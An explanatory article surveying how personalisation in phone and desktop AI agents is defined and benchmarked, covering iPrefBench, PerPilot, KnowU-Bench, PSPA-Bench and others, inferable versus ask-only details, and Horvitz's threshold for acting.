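# Personalisation in AI assistants that act for individual users: what counts and how it is measured

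## Assistants that act for one person, and what they know about that person

A personal AI assistant is software that carries out requests for an individual user, such as finding a flight, answering a message or adding a meeting to the calendar. Current assistants run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Personalisation means that the same request can lead to different actions depending on who makes it. For example, "Call mom" should dial a different number for almost every user. Since 2025, researchers have published a series of tests for this ability. These tests are hard to design because the request alone doesn't determine the correct response.

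### From answering to acting

A chatbot returns text and the user decides what to do with it, but an agent also takes actions. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a language model with tools that works in a loop, observing its surroundings, picking an action and observing the result until the task ends. A mobile agent runs this loop on a phone, and each action is small. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test built at Apple and Ohio State University, the agent sees a screenshot at each step and can then tap a point, type, swipe, go to the home screen, wait, stop or send the user a question.

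The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters most when the software guesses wrong about the user. A chatbot that wrongly assumes the user likes Thai food makes a suggestion the user can ignore, while an agent with the same assumption books the table. Ning and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for a round trip but given no dates. It never treated the dates as something the user might care about, so it booked the trip with the dates the app had pre-filled. In another task, the user wants to repay a friend who bought both tickets for last night's show, but the request gives neither the friend's name nor the amount. The agent in that run asked for both and learned that the user owed Theo Nguyen $85. In a real app, a wrong guess would have sent money to the wrong person or sent Theo the wrong amount. Such mistakes are easy to miss because every tap works and the app shows its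 usual confirmation.

Google's and Apple's assistants can now access much of this personal material. Eligible users can connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Wallet to Google's Gemini assistant, which also uses past chats if its Memory setting is on (Google, *About personalization with Connected Apps*). In October 2026, Priyadarshini reported that Gemini can use a driver's apps to suggest restaurants that match the driver's preferences (*Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel*, 2026). In November, Woodward announced that Google had made Tasks in Gemini free in six countries and was connecting it more closely to Google's office apps so that it could do things for the user (*Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026). Apple released a new Siri with iOS 27 in September 2026 (Christoffel, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, 2026). Its features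 include personal context and actions inside apps (iClarified, *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta*, 2026), and it can access messages and emails, according to Ahmed (*How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*, 2026).

### One request with three gaps

Ning and colleagues illustrate the problem with the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can get the date from the phone's clock, but it also needs a restaurant, a time and a party size, none of which the user has stated.

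A user might ask an agent to book dinner for tomorrow without giving the restaurant, the time or the party size. If the user's past reservations keep returning to one restaurant, the agent can work out which one they mean, and asking would hand back part of the work it was supposed to take over. Ning and colleagues call this kind of detail inferable. They class the time and party size as ask-only, because these depend on tomorrow's dinner and only the user knows them. An agent that guesses them without asking may book the wrong table.

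Ning and colleagues argue that past bookings cannot settle the time and head count for a new one, because those details describe the current occasion. That seems right for most diners, but it is clearly less firm for someone who has always booked for two at eight, whose past bookings could count as evidence of both.

### Where the missing details come from

*PerPilot* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for missing personal details in its own memory, then in the phone's apps, and asks the user only if both fail. The memory starts empty and fills up with pairs such as "mom" and "Susan". When a request contains personalised elements, meaning words or phrases whose meaning varies by user, the system fills in any that are in memory and searches the apps for the rest. A language model picks the app most likely to hold the answer and writes a short task for the agent,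 such as fetching the home address from the shopping app Taobao. The system then saves the result in memory for later requests.

Wang and colleagues put the user last because frequent questions make an assistant tiresome. They justify checking memory and apps first by observing that personal facts tend to stay the same for long periods and that widely used apps often contain them. Both observations hold for a mother's name, or for a home address until the user moves, but neither holds for the size of tomorrow's dinner party. For the restaurant request, an agent that follows this order could search memory and every app and still have to ask the user. Worse, it could find the party size from the last booking and use that.

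Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between historical data, which exists before the task starts and describes relatively stable traits, and interaction data, which arises during the task and reflects what the user wants at that moment. The name of the usual restaurant is in the historical data, but the agent can learn the party size only by starting an interaction with the user.

### The parts of a test

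A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, which lets researchers compare agents on equal terms. A benchmark for personal requests also needs a test user. In iPrefBench, this user is Jordan Avery, a fictional character whose reservations, payments, messages and workouts are recorded across 26 mock iPhone apps.

At the start, the agent receives the request and Jordan's activity history, a dated list of 3,051 events in plain language. The events include a $300 transfer to savings in August 2025, a friend's message about a monthly brunch, and Jordan's past reservations. The agent does not receive the user profile, a structured list of facts and preferences that the researchers derived from the same data and use as an answer key. For details that no history could supply, such as a time of half past seven and a party of four, the researchers write a separate hidden note for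 the task.

If the agent asks a question, a second language model, the user simulator, replies as Jordan, using the profile and the hidden note. Ning and colleagues instruct it to answer only what the agent asks. A simulator that volunteered more might give the party size when asked about the time, and the test would no longer measure whether the agent had noticed that the party size was missing.

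The agent now opens the restaurant app and makes the booking. The full record of the attempt, including screens, actions, questions and the final answer, is called the trajectory. To grade it, the researchers have written a rubric, which is a list of criteria for this one task. The reservation must exist, it must be at the usual restaurant, and the time and party size must be the ones Jordan wanted. A language model, called the LLM judge, compares the trajectory with each criterion and marks it as passed or failed. The judge also gets the time on the simulated phone, which it needs to work out what "tomorrow" meant.

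This arrangement works only if the agent and the judge see different information. An agent that could read the profile would have nothing to infer, and a judge without the hidden note could not tell a correct party size from a default that merely looked right. iPrefBench divides the information as follows.

| | Agent | User simulator | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity history | yes | no | no |
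| User profile | no | yes | yes |
| Hidden note for the task | only by asking | yes | yes |
| Rubric | no | no | yes |

### Earlier ideas about personal software

Researchers wanted software that fits one person long before language models existed, but they long disagreed about what that meant. Fan and Poole (2003), in *Perspectives on Personalization*, reviewed about a hundred works from six disciplines. By personalization, architects meant a pleasant and functional personal space, while some computer scientists meant a toolbox of web technologies. For marketing, Fan and Poole used Riecken's definition from 2000, which was building customer loyalty through a one-to-one relationship, by understanding each individual's needs and helping to satisfy a goal in a given context. Their own definition, adapted from an earlier one by Blom, covers any process that changes a system's functions, interface,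 content or distinctiveness to make it more relevant to "an individual or a category of individuals".

That definition is too loose for an agent with access to a booking app, because relevance comes in degrees and a table at the wrong restaurant is simply wrong. The word "category" is also a problem, since an agent can know where people like Jordan eat without knowing where Jordan eats. The journal article *What Is Personalization?* (Fan and Poole, 2006) returned to the subject. Wang and colleagues cite it and Riecken for their own starting point, which drops the category and refers only to tailoring content or services to a particular individual.

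*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes built at MIT that learned one user's habits and acted on them. One sorted email and the other scheduled meetings. Each agent recorded every situation and what the user did in it. When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent found the most similar recorded situations (the closest five, for example), predicted an action from them and calculated its confidence in the prediction. It suggested the action if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking if its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could set them higher for actions that were hard to reverse.

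Maes and Kozierok also said that the method could work only if each user's behaviour was repetitive and differed a lot from other users'. Without repetition, the agent has no regularities to learn. The choice of a usual restaurant meets both conditions, but the size of tomorrow's party does not meet the first. These conditions already contain much of the later distinction between details an assistant can infer and details it has to ask for.

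Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) discusses when software should act at all. Its twelve principles include asking the user about key uncertainties, while weighing the annoyance of needless questions, and limiting the harm from poor guesses. LookOut, his test system at Microsoft, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the likely benefits and harms, it waited, asked, or drafted an appointment. If it could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

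Horvitz put the choice between acting and holding back into a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the user has a certain goal $G$, and let $u(A,G)$ be the value of taking action $A$ when the user does have it, with $\neg$ for "not". The expected value of acting is

$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G),$$

and the expected value of doing nothing is

$$p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).$$

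The two are equal at a threshold $p^*$, and acting pays only above it. Solving for the threshold gives

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}.$$

The threshold is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of failing to act when the user wanted it. Suppose, for illustration, that a wanted action and correctly holding back are each worth 1, and a missed opportunity is worth 0.4. If the unwanted action is a draft appointment that the user can delete, worth 0.8, the agent should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.25. If it is a payment to the wrong person, worth 0, the threshold rises to 0.625. The same evidence about the user can therefore be enough to justify drafting an appointment but not making a payment.

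### Phone tests with nothing personal in them

The first large tests of phone agents did not address these questions. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks across 20 Android apps. Each task comes from a template whose blanks are filled with random values at the start of each run. The calendar template, for example, names the app and gives the event's date, hour, title, description and length. After the run, code checks whether the phone has an event with those values.

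This was a good solution to a problem with many earlier tests, which compared an agent's actions step by step with a human demonstration. That comparison is misleading when several routes lead to the same result. But the method works because the request contains every fact that the checking code needs. Tests of this type therefore leave "nothing to infer or ask", as Ning and colleagues put it. Random values produce millions of different tasks, all for the same user. Before each task, the phone's clock resets to the same afternoon in October 2023. The apps need no login, and the agent starts with no knowledge of the phone's owner.

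Wang and colleagues compared seven earlier phone benchmarks and environments, including AndroidWorld, and found that none included personalised tasks. The tests had agents set an alarm for 7:30, whereas people also ask for an alarm at their usual wake-up time. AndroidWorld is still used to measure whether an agent can operate a phone. *MAPLE* (2026), a November paper on a new mobile agent, calls it the "standard proving ground" for skills such as locating the right control on a screen.

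Some later benchmarks filled half of the gap by supplying either a user history or someone to ask. MobileWorld, from 2026, leaves details out of its requests and lets the agent ask for them, but it supplies no history, so an agent would be correct to ask for the name of the usual restaurant. Ning and colleagues point to other benchmarks that supply a history but nobody to ask, so an agent could only guess the party size. Testing the whole restaurant request requires both. Someone must also decide which restaurant "my usual restaurant" refers to, so that the checking code has a name to look for. AndroidWorld's templates already supplied such details.

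## Deciding whether an instruction is personalised

Before grading an agent on a request such as "book my usual restaurant", evaluators have to decide which parts of it are personal. One simple check is to imagine two people sending an assistant exactly the same words. The instruction is personalised if the right result differs between them, because the agent then needs to know who sent it.

Four benchmarks published between August 2025 and October 2026 define personalised instructions in ways that conflict even on simple requests. Wang and colleagues list an order for takeout dumplings as having no personalised element, while *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "order me lunch" to show how much an agent has to know about its user.

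### Words that mean something different for each user

Wang and colleagues define a personalised instruction as one that contains ambiguous, user-specific elements. These elements reflect the user's preferences and routines, which are "typically stable and consistent" over a long period. Examples include "Play my favorite song" and a request to set an alarm for "my usual wake-up time".

A language model applies the definition, using a test in its prompt. An instruction is personalised if it contains words that the user would need to clarify, or words whose meaning varies between people or devices. The prompt adds three rules:

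- Words with a unique executable meaning, such as the app names QQ and WeChat, are not personalised elements.
- If the model thinks something is not a personalised element, it should simply leave it out.
- Specific personal names never count, whether Chinese or English, but "abstract names" such as "friend" do.

The model should classify a request to search TikTok for a video about "my school" and share it with "my friend" as personalised, and return those two phrases. If the video is about Mr. Beast and the recipient is Bob, it should classify the request as not personalised. Seven experts rated the dataset's 75 instructions against the same test, giving them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for containing personalised elements.

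The rule about names conflicts with the two-person check. "Call David" should dial a different number on almost every phone, so it is personalised by that check. But unlike "mom", "David" is a name an agent can search for in the contacts and will probably find. Searching for a phrase like "my favorite takeout" is useless, and an agent without PerPilot failed this way in an example from Wang and colleagues. The rules roughly pick out the words that don't work as search terms. Chen and colleagues seem to draw a similar line when they class a call to the contact "Son (Qiang)", whose label already identifies the son, as an ordinary task.

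The definition also doesn't quite match the test, because it covers only things that stay stable, while the test includes anything the user would have to clarify. In one worked example, PerPilot looks up "my friend" in WeChat, finds the name "jack" and saves the pair in memory for later requests. But most people have more than one friend, and the user may mean a different one next time. Of the 75 instructions, 40 mention a friend.

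Wang and colleagues sort the instructions into three levels by counting personalised elements and apps:

| Level | Personalised elements | Apps | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | 32 | connect to the dormitory WiFi |
| Normal | several | one | 21 | play a favourite song and forward it to a friend |
| Hard | several | several | 22 | navigate home, then message a friend in another app |

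The levels correlate strongly with the number of steps in the task (0.86). They are a weaker guide to how hard it is to find out about the user, because a home address saved in a shopping app and a favourite song that the agent has to work out from months of listening each count as one element.

### Instructions that come from a profile

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PSPA-BENCH*, start from the user and not from the wording. Let $Q$ be the set of all possible instructions and $\rho_u$ the profile of user $u$. The profile determines how likely this user is to give each instruction, which is a probability distribution written $\mathcal{D}_Q^{\rho_u}$. A personalised instruction at time $t$ is a draw from that distribution:

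$$q_t^u \sim \mathcal{D}_Q^{\rho_u}.$$

The agent's immediate objective is then to carry out the current instruction. Its long-term objective is to build up experience with this user and do better on later instructions from the same profile.

Nie and colleagues break each task into a graph of small steps, with arrows showing which steps must come before others. Some steps are fixed for everyone, such as entering the search page, while flexible steps depend on the user's preferences, such as picking a product category. Any route through the graph from start to finish completes the task. To write an instruction, they turn the flexible steps into blanks in a template and fill each blank with a value from the user's preferences. A shopping template, for example, has blanks for the product category and price range.

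This is a different idea from the two-person check, and a little notation makes the difference clear. Write $y(q,u)$ for the correct result when user $u$ gives instruction $q$. The two-person check is whether some pair of users $u$ and $v$ exists for which

$$y(q,u) \neq y(q,v).$$

The definition in PSPA-Bench concerns $P(q \mid u)$, the probability that user $u$ gives instruction $q$. This probability can differ between users without the correct action differing, and vice versa. "Call mom" may be equally common among all users, but the correct number differs. A request to search a named app for running shoes of a named brand at a named price is far more likely from some users than from others, but the correct search is the same for everyone.

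### Vague requests and missing details

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a personal agent's work into three cases. The user may give a complete instruction, a vague one that leaves out preferences, or none at all. When there is no instruction, the agent suggests something that fits the user's routine. In the paper's benchmark, the agent has only past records and cannot ask the user questions.

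Chen and colleagues use nearly the same division but add a simulated user who answers questions. Their general tasks are explicit instructions that need no inference about the user. Personalised tasks are vague requests, such as "Order me lunch", that depend on preferences in a hidden profile. The agent has to work out these preferences by studying a log of past actions or by asking the user. Proactive tasks have no instruction. The agent sees the log, the time, the place and the state of the phone, and either acts, proposes an action or stays silent. For example, it might switch off an alarm on a Friday night because this user always does so.

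Ning and colleagues apply the label to single details within a request. For a task $t$, let $U_t$ be the set of details that depend on the user and that the instruction leaves open. Each has one intended value and exactly one source, so the set splits into two parts that do not overlap:

$$U_t = U_t^{\text{infer}} \cup U_t^{\text{ask}}, \qquad U_t^{\text{infer}} \cap U_t^{\text{ask}} = \varnothing.$$

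A detail is inferable if the activity history contains consistent evidence for it, either a dominant pattern or an explicit fact. Otherwise, it is ask-only. One request can have both kinds, and the average iPrefBench task has about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only ones.

When the evidence for a detail was weak or mixed, iPrefBench's reviewers changed the fictional user's recorded past until it supported a clear preference. That is reasonable for a test that needs one right answer, but it excludes the unclear histories that are common among real users. For example, if someone splits their orders evenly between two delivery apps, their history narrows the choice to those two but doesn't show which one they prefer. Whether an agent should ask then depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and how bad a mistake would be, as in Horvitz's 1999 calculation.

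KnowU-Bench contains both kinds of detail but does not label them. In one task, the user wants the agent to clear the shopping cart of clothes "that I do not like". Chen and colleagues expect the agent to ask, because the logs contain too little about this user's taste in clothes. In another task, about clothes that are too expensive, the agent should work out from the logs which shopping app the user means.

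### Routines, contacts, preferences and apps

Most of the missing details in these benchmarks concern a routine, a contact, a preference or the choice of an app. Each type of detail is usually found in particular places and tends to lead to particular errors.

An instruction can refer to a routine, such as a request to set an alarm for "my usual wake-up time". The agent has to find both the time and the days the habit covers, usually from the clock app or the record of past alarms. One of the test users in KnowU-Bench, a professor named Aiden Lin, has a 07:30 alarm that he turns off on Friday nights. The most common time in his history is 07:30, which is right if he makes the request on a Tuesday but would wake him early on Saturday if he makes it on a Friday.

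Routines also change, so an agent can follow a pattern that is out of date. Ning and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to start recording "my usual morning workout". It found many morning runs in the history and started recording a run. But over the past month the user had stopped running in the morning and taken up cycling along the coast, with rides recorded on 4, 7, 9 and 11 August.

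If an instruction mentions "mom", the agent has to work out who she is and then find her phone number or account. These details may be in the contacts, in a messaging app, or in the agent's memory if it has looked them up before. On a phone where the user's mother is listed as "Susan", a search for "mom" could return nothing, or it could return a contact such as "Leo's mom". The agent may also need to know how the user communicates. In KnowU-Bench, a 19-year-old student named Lucas Jensen wants the agent to "ask my mom for some money". Chen and colleagues expect a casual text message with slang and emoji, because that is how Lucas writes. A formal message to the right number loses marks, and so does a phone call.

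"Order me lunch" leaves even more unspecified. Chen and colleagues say the agent should look in the user's history for the app, dietary limits, budget and payment method. In Aiden's log for January, he checks that a lunch contains no peanut oil, orders Kung Pao chicken with the note "no peanuts", and buys a Japanese rice bowl through the delivery app Tuantuan. Kung Pao chicken usually comes with peanuts, so an agent that repeated the order without the note would probably send him a dish containing an ingredient he avoids.

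Among these preferences, avoiding certain foods matters most to Aiden, followed by paying a sensible price, then using his favourite app and payment method. An agent that prioritised the app could follow one of his preferences and still choose the wrong lunch.

Choosing the right app can be the only hard part of a task. KnowU-Bench has two food delivery apps, Tuantuan and Chilemei, which work in much the same way but look different and have different shops. Nothing on either screen shows which one the user prefers, so the evidence has to come from past orders. If the agent picks the wrong delivery app, the food still arrives, but the mistake is more serious when the app holds the user's own data. In the task about expensive clothes, the agent understood what to remove, but it deleted the items from the cart in Taodian, although this user mainly shops in Jingdian.

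The four groups do not cover everything. In an example from Ning and colleagues, an agent buying a game controller has to know which console the user owns, which is neither a habit nor a taste. Facts about possessions, addresses and schools are most like contacts, because each has one correct value and the agent has to find out where it is stored on the user's phone.

### Borderline cases

The four definitions agree on whether "book my usual restaurant" is personalised, but they disagree on requests that are unusually complete or temporary, or unlike the user's normal behaviour. They also disagree on choices that no word in the request refers to.

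| Request | PerPilot, by Wang and colleagues | PSPA-Bench, by Nie and colleagues | KnowU-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | iPrefBench, by Ning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spells out every preference | no | yes, if the profile produced it | no, a general task | no, nothing is missing |
| Leaves out a one-off detail | only if a word stands for it | yes, if the profile produced it | unclear | yes, ask-only |
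| Contradicts a past habit | no | yes, if the profile produced it | no, if the request is explicit | included, though the detail is not missing |
| Leaves out a preference that no word points to | no | yes, if the profile produced it | yes | yes, inferable |

The PSPA-Bench column never changes, because that definition depends on where an instruction came from and not on what it leaves open.

An agent can book a table for four at Harborline Seafood at 7:30 tomorrow evening without knowing anything else about the user. KnowU-Bench deliberately includes such requests as a baseline for whether an agent can operate the phone at all. PerPilot's dataset also contains some, though apparently less deliberately. In ten of its 32 simple instructions, including "call David", an alarm for 7:30 and a transfer of 100 yuan to Bob, the field for the personalised element is empty. These instructions could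 serve as controls to show whether an agent invents a personal meaning where there is none. But Wang and colleagues describe all 75 instructions in the dataset as personalised, so a success rate over the whole set combines personalised and non-personalised tasks.

A fully specified request can still go better for some users than for others. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, gave agents matched tasks on app screens filled with different users' content. Success rates for the best-served and worst-served users differed by up to 9.3 percentage points. In a related analysis of recorded phone use, a user clearly asked for the delivery status of an order, but the user's own content led the agent to tap the shop's name instead of the tracking button. None of the four definitions covers this problem, because it comes from differences in the screen.

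The definitions differ most on one-off details. Ning and colleagues describe a request for a ride "with friends". Five people needed seats, which only the user knew, and the agent assumed at most four and booked a car one seat short. In iPrefBench, the group size is clearly ask-only. PerPilot's definition excludes it because it is not a stable preference, but PerPilot's test might flag the word "friends". Even then, the prompt would lead the agent to look for names rather than a number. If the user had just written "get us a ride", there might be no word to flag.

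KnowU-Bench is less clear here. Its definition refers to preferences in the user's profile, and a group of five is not a preference. However, the agent can ask the simulated user, who also receives instructions for the specific task, so the researchers could include a detail like group size there without changing the method. In PSPA-Bench the question would hardly come up, because if a template had a blank for the number of people, the researchers would fill it in before the agent saw the instruction.

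Temporary needs seem to be a large part of ordinary phone use. Lyu and colleagues compared each person's later requests with their earlier ones, using two months of records from 91 Android users. One-off "moment" intents were the largest group for most users. On average, a user had around ten requests that reflected a recurring preference and three to five that reflected a routine, though some users had no identifiable routine. These figures do not measure how often an agent would need to ask for more information, because a one-off request may already include everything it needs. But they suggest that a definition limited to stable habits leaves out much of what people want from their phones.

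When a request contradicts a user's habit, the right action is usually clear. If a user who normally takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium car for a special trip, the agent should book the premium car. "Premium" is not a personalised element under PerPilot's test, and KnowU-Bench would class an explicit request as general. Ning and colleagues nevertheless include 11 tasks like this in iPrefBench. The type of car is not a missing detail under their own formal definition, because the user has stated it. These tasks check whether an agent that can see thousands of past events will set them aside when the user asks for something different.

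That check is useful because it can only be tested with an agent that knows something about the user. It also shows that looking for gaps is not quite enough to find the requests where personal knowledge matters. Here the user's history adds nothing to a correct answer and can only do harm.

Many requests override a user's habits only in part. In one KnowU-Bench task, the user wants a light lunch on a reasonable budget and says the agent may follow the usual app preference but need not if there is a better trade-off, so the habit still counts but carries less weight. In an iPrefBench task, the user wants dinner somewhere nice and is in the mood for Japanese food "this time". This decides the cuisine for the evening, but the user's habit of choosing bar seating at an izakaya, a Japanese pub, still applies. The agent booked an izakaya but left the seating at "No Preference".

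The main weakness of a test based on words is that it can miss preferences the request doesn't mention, such as the choice of seat in the seating example. In one KnowU-Bench task, the user asks for a post about a software upgrade on the social network Mastodon but doesn't say who should see it. This user normally shares posts with followers only, and the agent made the post public. PerPilot's test would find no ambiguous word in the request and would treat it as ready to execute. The order for takeout dumplings has the same problem, because "dumplings" is clear enough but the restaurant, the delivery app and the address all depend on the user.

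A test based on missing details finds these cases, but it's hard to decide which missing details should count. A restaurant booking has many settings, and most users don't care about most of them. Ning and colleagues avoid the problem by having people decide in advance which details matter for each task. An agent in daily use has no such list and would have to judge whether this user cares about seating.

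### When the preferences are already in the instruction

PSPA-Bench has a more basic problem because the agent does not need the user's profile to carry out the instruction. Suppose a fictional user's profile includes a preference for a certain brand of running shoe at 300 to 500 yuan. The template turns this into a request to find that brand of shoe, at that price, on a named app. The request already contains the preferences, so an agent without the profile would run the same search for anyone. A high score may therefore show that an agent can follow instructions with several conditions, but reveal little about whether it knows the user.

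One possible reply from Nie and colleagues is that they also vary the clarity of the instructions. At high clarity, the user writes full sentences. At medium clarity, the request is shorter and the price is approximate. At low clarity, the request is only a string of terms, such as the app, brand, product and price, followed by "cart" if the agent should add the item to the cart. People do type like this, and an agent has to work out what they want it to do.

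However, the low-clarity templates that Nie and colleagues publish for shopping, music and dining fill in every blank. The shopping template still gives the brand, category, price range and app. The templates remove only grammar, which the agent can reconstruct without knowing anything about the person. Nie and colleagues describe personalised instructions as often containing implicit preferences, such as a deal that matches "your usual budget". A template that left the price blank, so that the agent had to discover the user's budget, would fit that description much better.

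Another reply is that the blanks do not cover every choice. The dining instructions give a type of cuisine and a price range, but the agent still has to pick a restaurant, and the task's checklist marks that step as flexible. Two users could also reach the same restaurant in different ways, one by searching for keywords and the other by setting filters. The benchmark does leave room for personal behaviour here, but it has little effect on the grade. The language model that grades the attempt is given the screenshots and the checklist but not the user's profile, and completing any of the listed routes is enough, so a restaurant would count as a selection whether or not it suits the user.

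The best reply is that the definition includes a long-term objective, so an agent that works for the same person for weeks is expected to improve as part of the task. Nie and colleagues test this by letting agents complete some tasks first, then comparing their later performance with that of agents without the earlier experience. Agents that keep a memory between tasks improved. With clearly worded instructions, the most capable of them, Mobile-Agent E, completed 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more of the flexible steps, depending on task complexity.

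This answers part of the objection, since no single instruction could show such a gain. But the agent may have learned about the apps rather than the user. Mobile-Agent E saves shortcuts for actions it has performed before, which would help with anybody's shopping. Comparing an experienced agent with an inexperienced one cannot separate the two explanations. It would be better to compare it with an agent that has the same amount of experience with a different user. If experience with the right user helped more, that would be evidence that the agent had learned about the user.

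The benchmark already has most of what a stricter test would need. Each early instruction states some of the user's preferences, such as a brand or a usual price. The researchers could omit those preferences from a later instruction and use the values in the user's profile as the correct answer. An agent would then have to remember the earlier shopping trips to fill the gap, and skill at following instructions would not be enough. Lyu and colleagues did something close to this with real requests. They removed preferences that the user's past records could supply, and had annotators choose the vague wording that best matched what the user probably meant.

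## Building a test user and fixing the correct answer

Once evaluators have decided which requests are personal, they need a user to make them. To test whether an agent can book someone's usual restaurant, they need a person who has one and must know for certain which it is. The evidence is in messages, bank records and past orders, which most people won't hand over. Nie and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict its collection. Even with the data, a researcher may be unable to tell which restaurant the person would mean.

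Researchers have tried recording real people, inventing one life in detail, and generating many users from templates.

### Recording real people

For *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) paid 95 Android users in mainland China to record what they did on their own phones for a month. Before doing something on the phone, participants could open the researchers' app, write their intention in one sentence and choose a type of location. The app then saved screenshots and taps while they carried out the task. Each person could make up to 12 uploads a day, and the study collected 21,437 recordings across 506 apps, with an average of 11.1 steps each.

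The recordings reflect real needs, but the collection method affected how people expressed them. Yang and colleagues encouraged participants to avoid ambiguous or overly simple wording. Someone who would have told an assistant "order my usual" therefore had a reason to spell out the order, which removes the gaps that a test of personal requests needs. The researchers also asked participants not to upload anything private, and they deleted recordings that obviously contained private information. A language model then checked the first and last screenshots of the rest, and people rechecked whatever it flagged. A message to a parent is probably less likely to be kept than a search for a video. The participants were also young, with an average age of 25.9, and two-thirds were students.

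Yang and colleagues warn that details in the screenshots could still identify someone after this screening. Tests on the data are also hard to repeat exactly. Most Chinese apps will not run on a simulated phone, so the researchers connected a physical one to a computer and checked by hand whether each task had succeeded.

FingerTip 20K records what each user did, but the evidence given to the agent is not always enough to predict it. In one of its two types of task, the agent predicts what the user wants to do from a short profile, the time, the place and up to 20 earlier intentions. Twenty people tried 400 of these predictions and got 30.3% right. They were strangers to the users, and a close friend might have done better, but apparently nobody could have worked out many of the "correct" answers from the evidence.

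*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower kind of record, logs from a platform where people watch videos and livestreams and also shop. Each of its 5,648 cases contains a search, up to 60 days of earlier activity and about 14 products the user looked at. The correct answer is the product the user bought. The average history has 187 interactions, including 18 orders.

They kept a shopping session only if the user searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. A user might start by searching for "campus ootd" (short for "outfit of the day") and finish with "oversized long-sleeve". The agent receives the vague search in one version of the test and the precise search in another.

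At least nine of the products the user rejected are in the same category as the one they bought. This matters because randomly chosen alternatives are mostly irrelevant to the search, so a model can rule them out without knowing anything about the user. With a vague search, GPT-5.2 picked the purchased product 95.9% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 25.6% of the time when they were products the user had seriously looked at.

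A purchase is imperfect evidence of what someone prefers. For APeB, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stock and the platform's ranking of products also influence what people buy. Someone may have bought the second-best shirt because the best one had sold out, and an agent that picked the better shirt would be marked wrong. Shopping histories still help predict purchases. UniSAR, a product-search model that the researchers trained on such records, found the purchased product in 14.1% of vague searches without any history and in 25.9% with it.

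To protect the shoppers, the researchers replaced their identities with random labels and made times and prices less exact. They also replaced identifying phrases with others of the same meaning, consistently across each case so that a search still matched its product. Because the lists of products are fixed, every agent faces the same choice. But the agent never operates a shop and has no user to answer its questions.

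### Inventing one life in detail

Jordan Avery, the fictional user of iPrefBench, first appeared in an earlier benchmark, *iOSWorld*. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built its 26 iPhone apps with the help of a coding model and filled them with Jordan's records. Jordan lives in San Francisco, works at Northstar Studio and is training for a half marathon. A Chipotle order in the delivery app has a matching charge in the banking app and a receipt in the email app. The same friends turn up in messages, payments and emails. The records must agree across apps because an agent may look for evidence in any of them, and a missing bank charge could suggest that Jordan had cancelled the order.

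iOSWorld has 133 tasks. Of these, 27 use one app and 60 use several. The other 46 require the agent to find a pattern in Jordan's data, such as the most common ride, and involve 4.4 apps on average. Jang and colleagues had people carry out all 175 candidate tasks by hand, and 44 needed corrections. Some referred to flight routes that didn't exist or got the name of a dish wrong. An invented life can easily contradict itself, and an agent could then lose marks for the researchers' mistake.

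*MyPCBench* (2026), also from Carnegie Mellon University, does something similar on a desktop computer. Its user is Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*. His 17 web apps hold about 17,000 linked records, including 1,429 bank transactions and 300 food deliveries. For example, a trip to Philadelphia appears in a lodging booking, card charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes, emails, chats and browsing history. A program generates all of this from one written description of Michael, and the computer returns to the same saved state before each task.

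The researchers chose a famous character because coding models have learned about his colleagues and habits and can fill in plausible details. The models being tested have probably learned about *The Office* too, so an agent might identify Pam Beesly as Michael's colleague without opening his contacts. But this would hardly help it work out his usual tip on food deliveries, which depends on the generated orders.

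The researchers drew the requests from 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased use cases from a chat server for users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They dropped near-duplicates and anything impossible on a simulated computer, such as phoning someone's mother. A coding model rewrote the rest to fit Michael's data, and at least two researchers reviewed each of the 184 tasks in the final set. This seems a good compromise, because researchers can test real people's requests without exposing their data. But people who join a chat server about AI assistants may want different things from most users.

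### Generating many users from templates

PSPA-Bench has 100 fictional users and 12,855 instructions, covering 22 apps. As the previous section described, Nie and colleagues write the instructions by filling the blanks in templates with each user's preferences. To make a user's requests vary over time, they give lasting and temporary preferences separate weights. The weight of a lasting preference grows with the time since the user last satisfied it:

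$$w_{\text{long}}(t)=\min\left\{W_{\max},\; b+(1-b)\,\frac{\ln(1+\tau(t))}{\ln(1+C)}\right\}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting weight, $C$ is the cycle length in days, $\tau(t)$ is the number of days into the current cycle and $W_{\max}$ is an upper limit. The weight of a temporary preference rises and falls in a sine wave. Nie and colleagues calculate the probability that an instruction reflects a lasting preference by dividing the lasting weight by the sum of the lasting and temporary weights.

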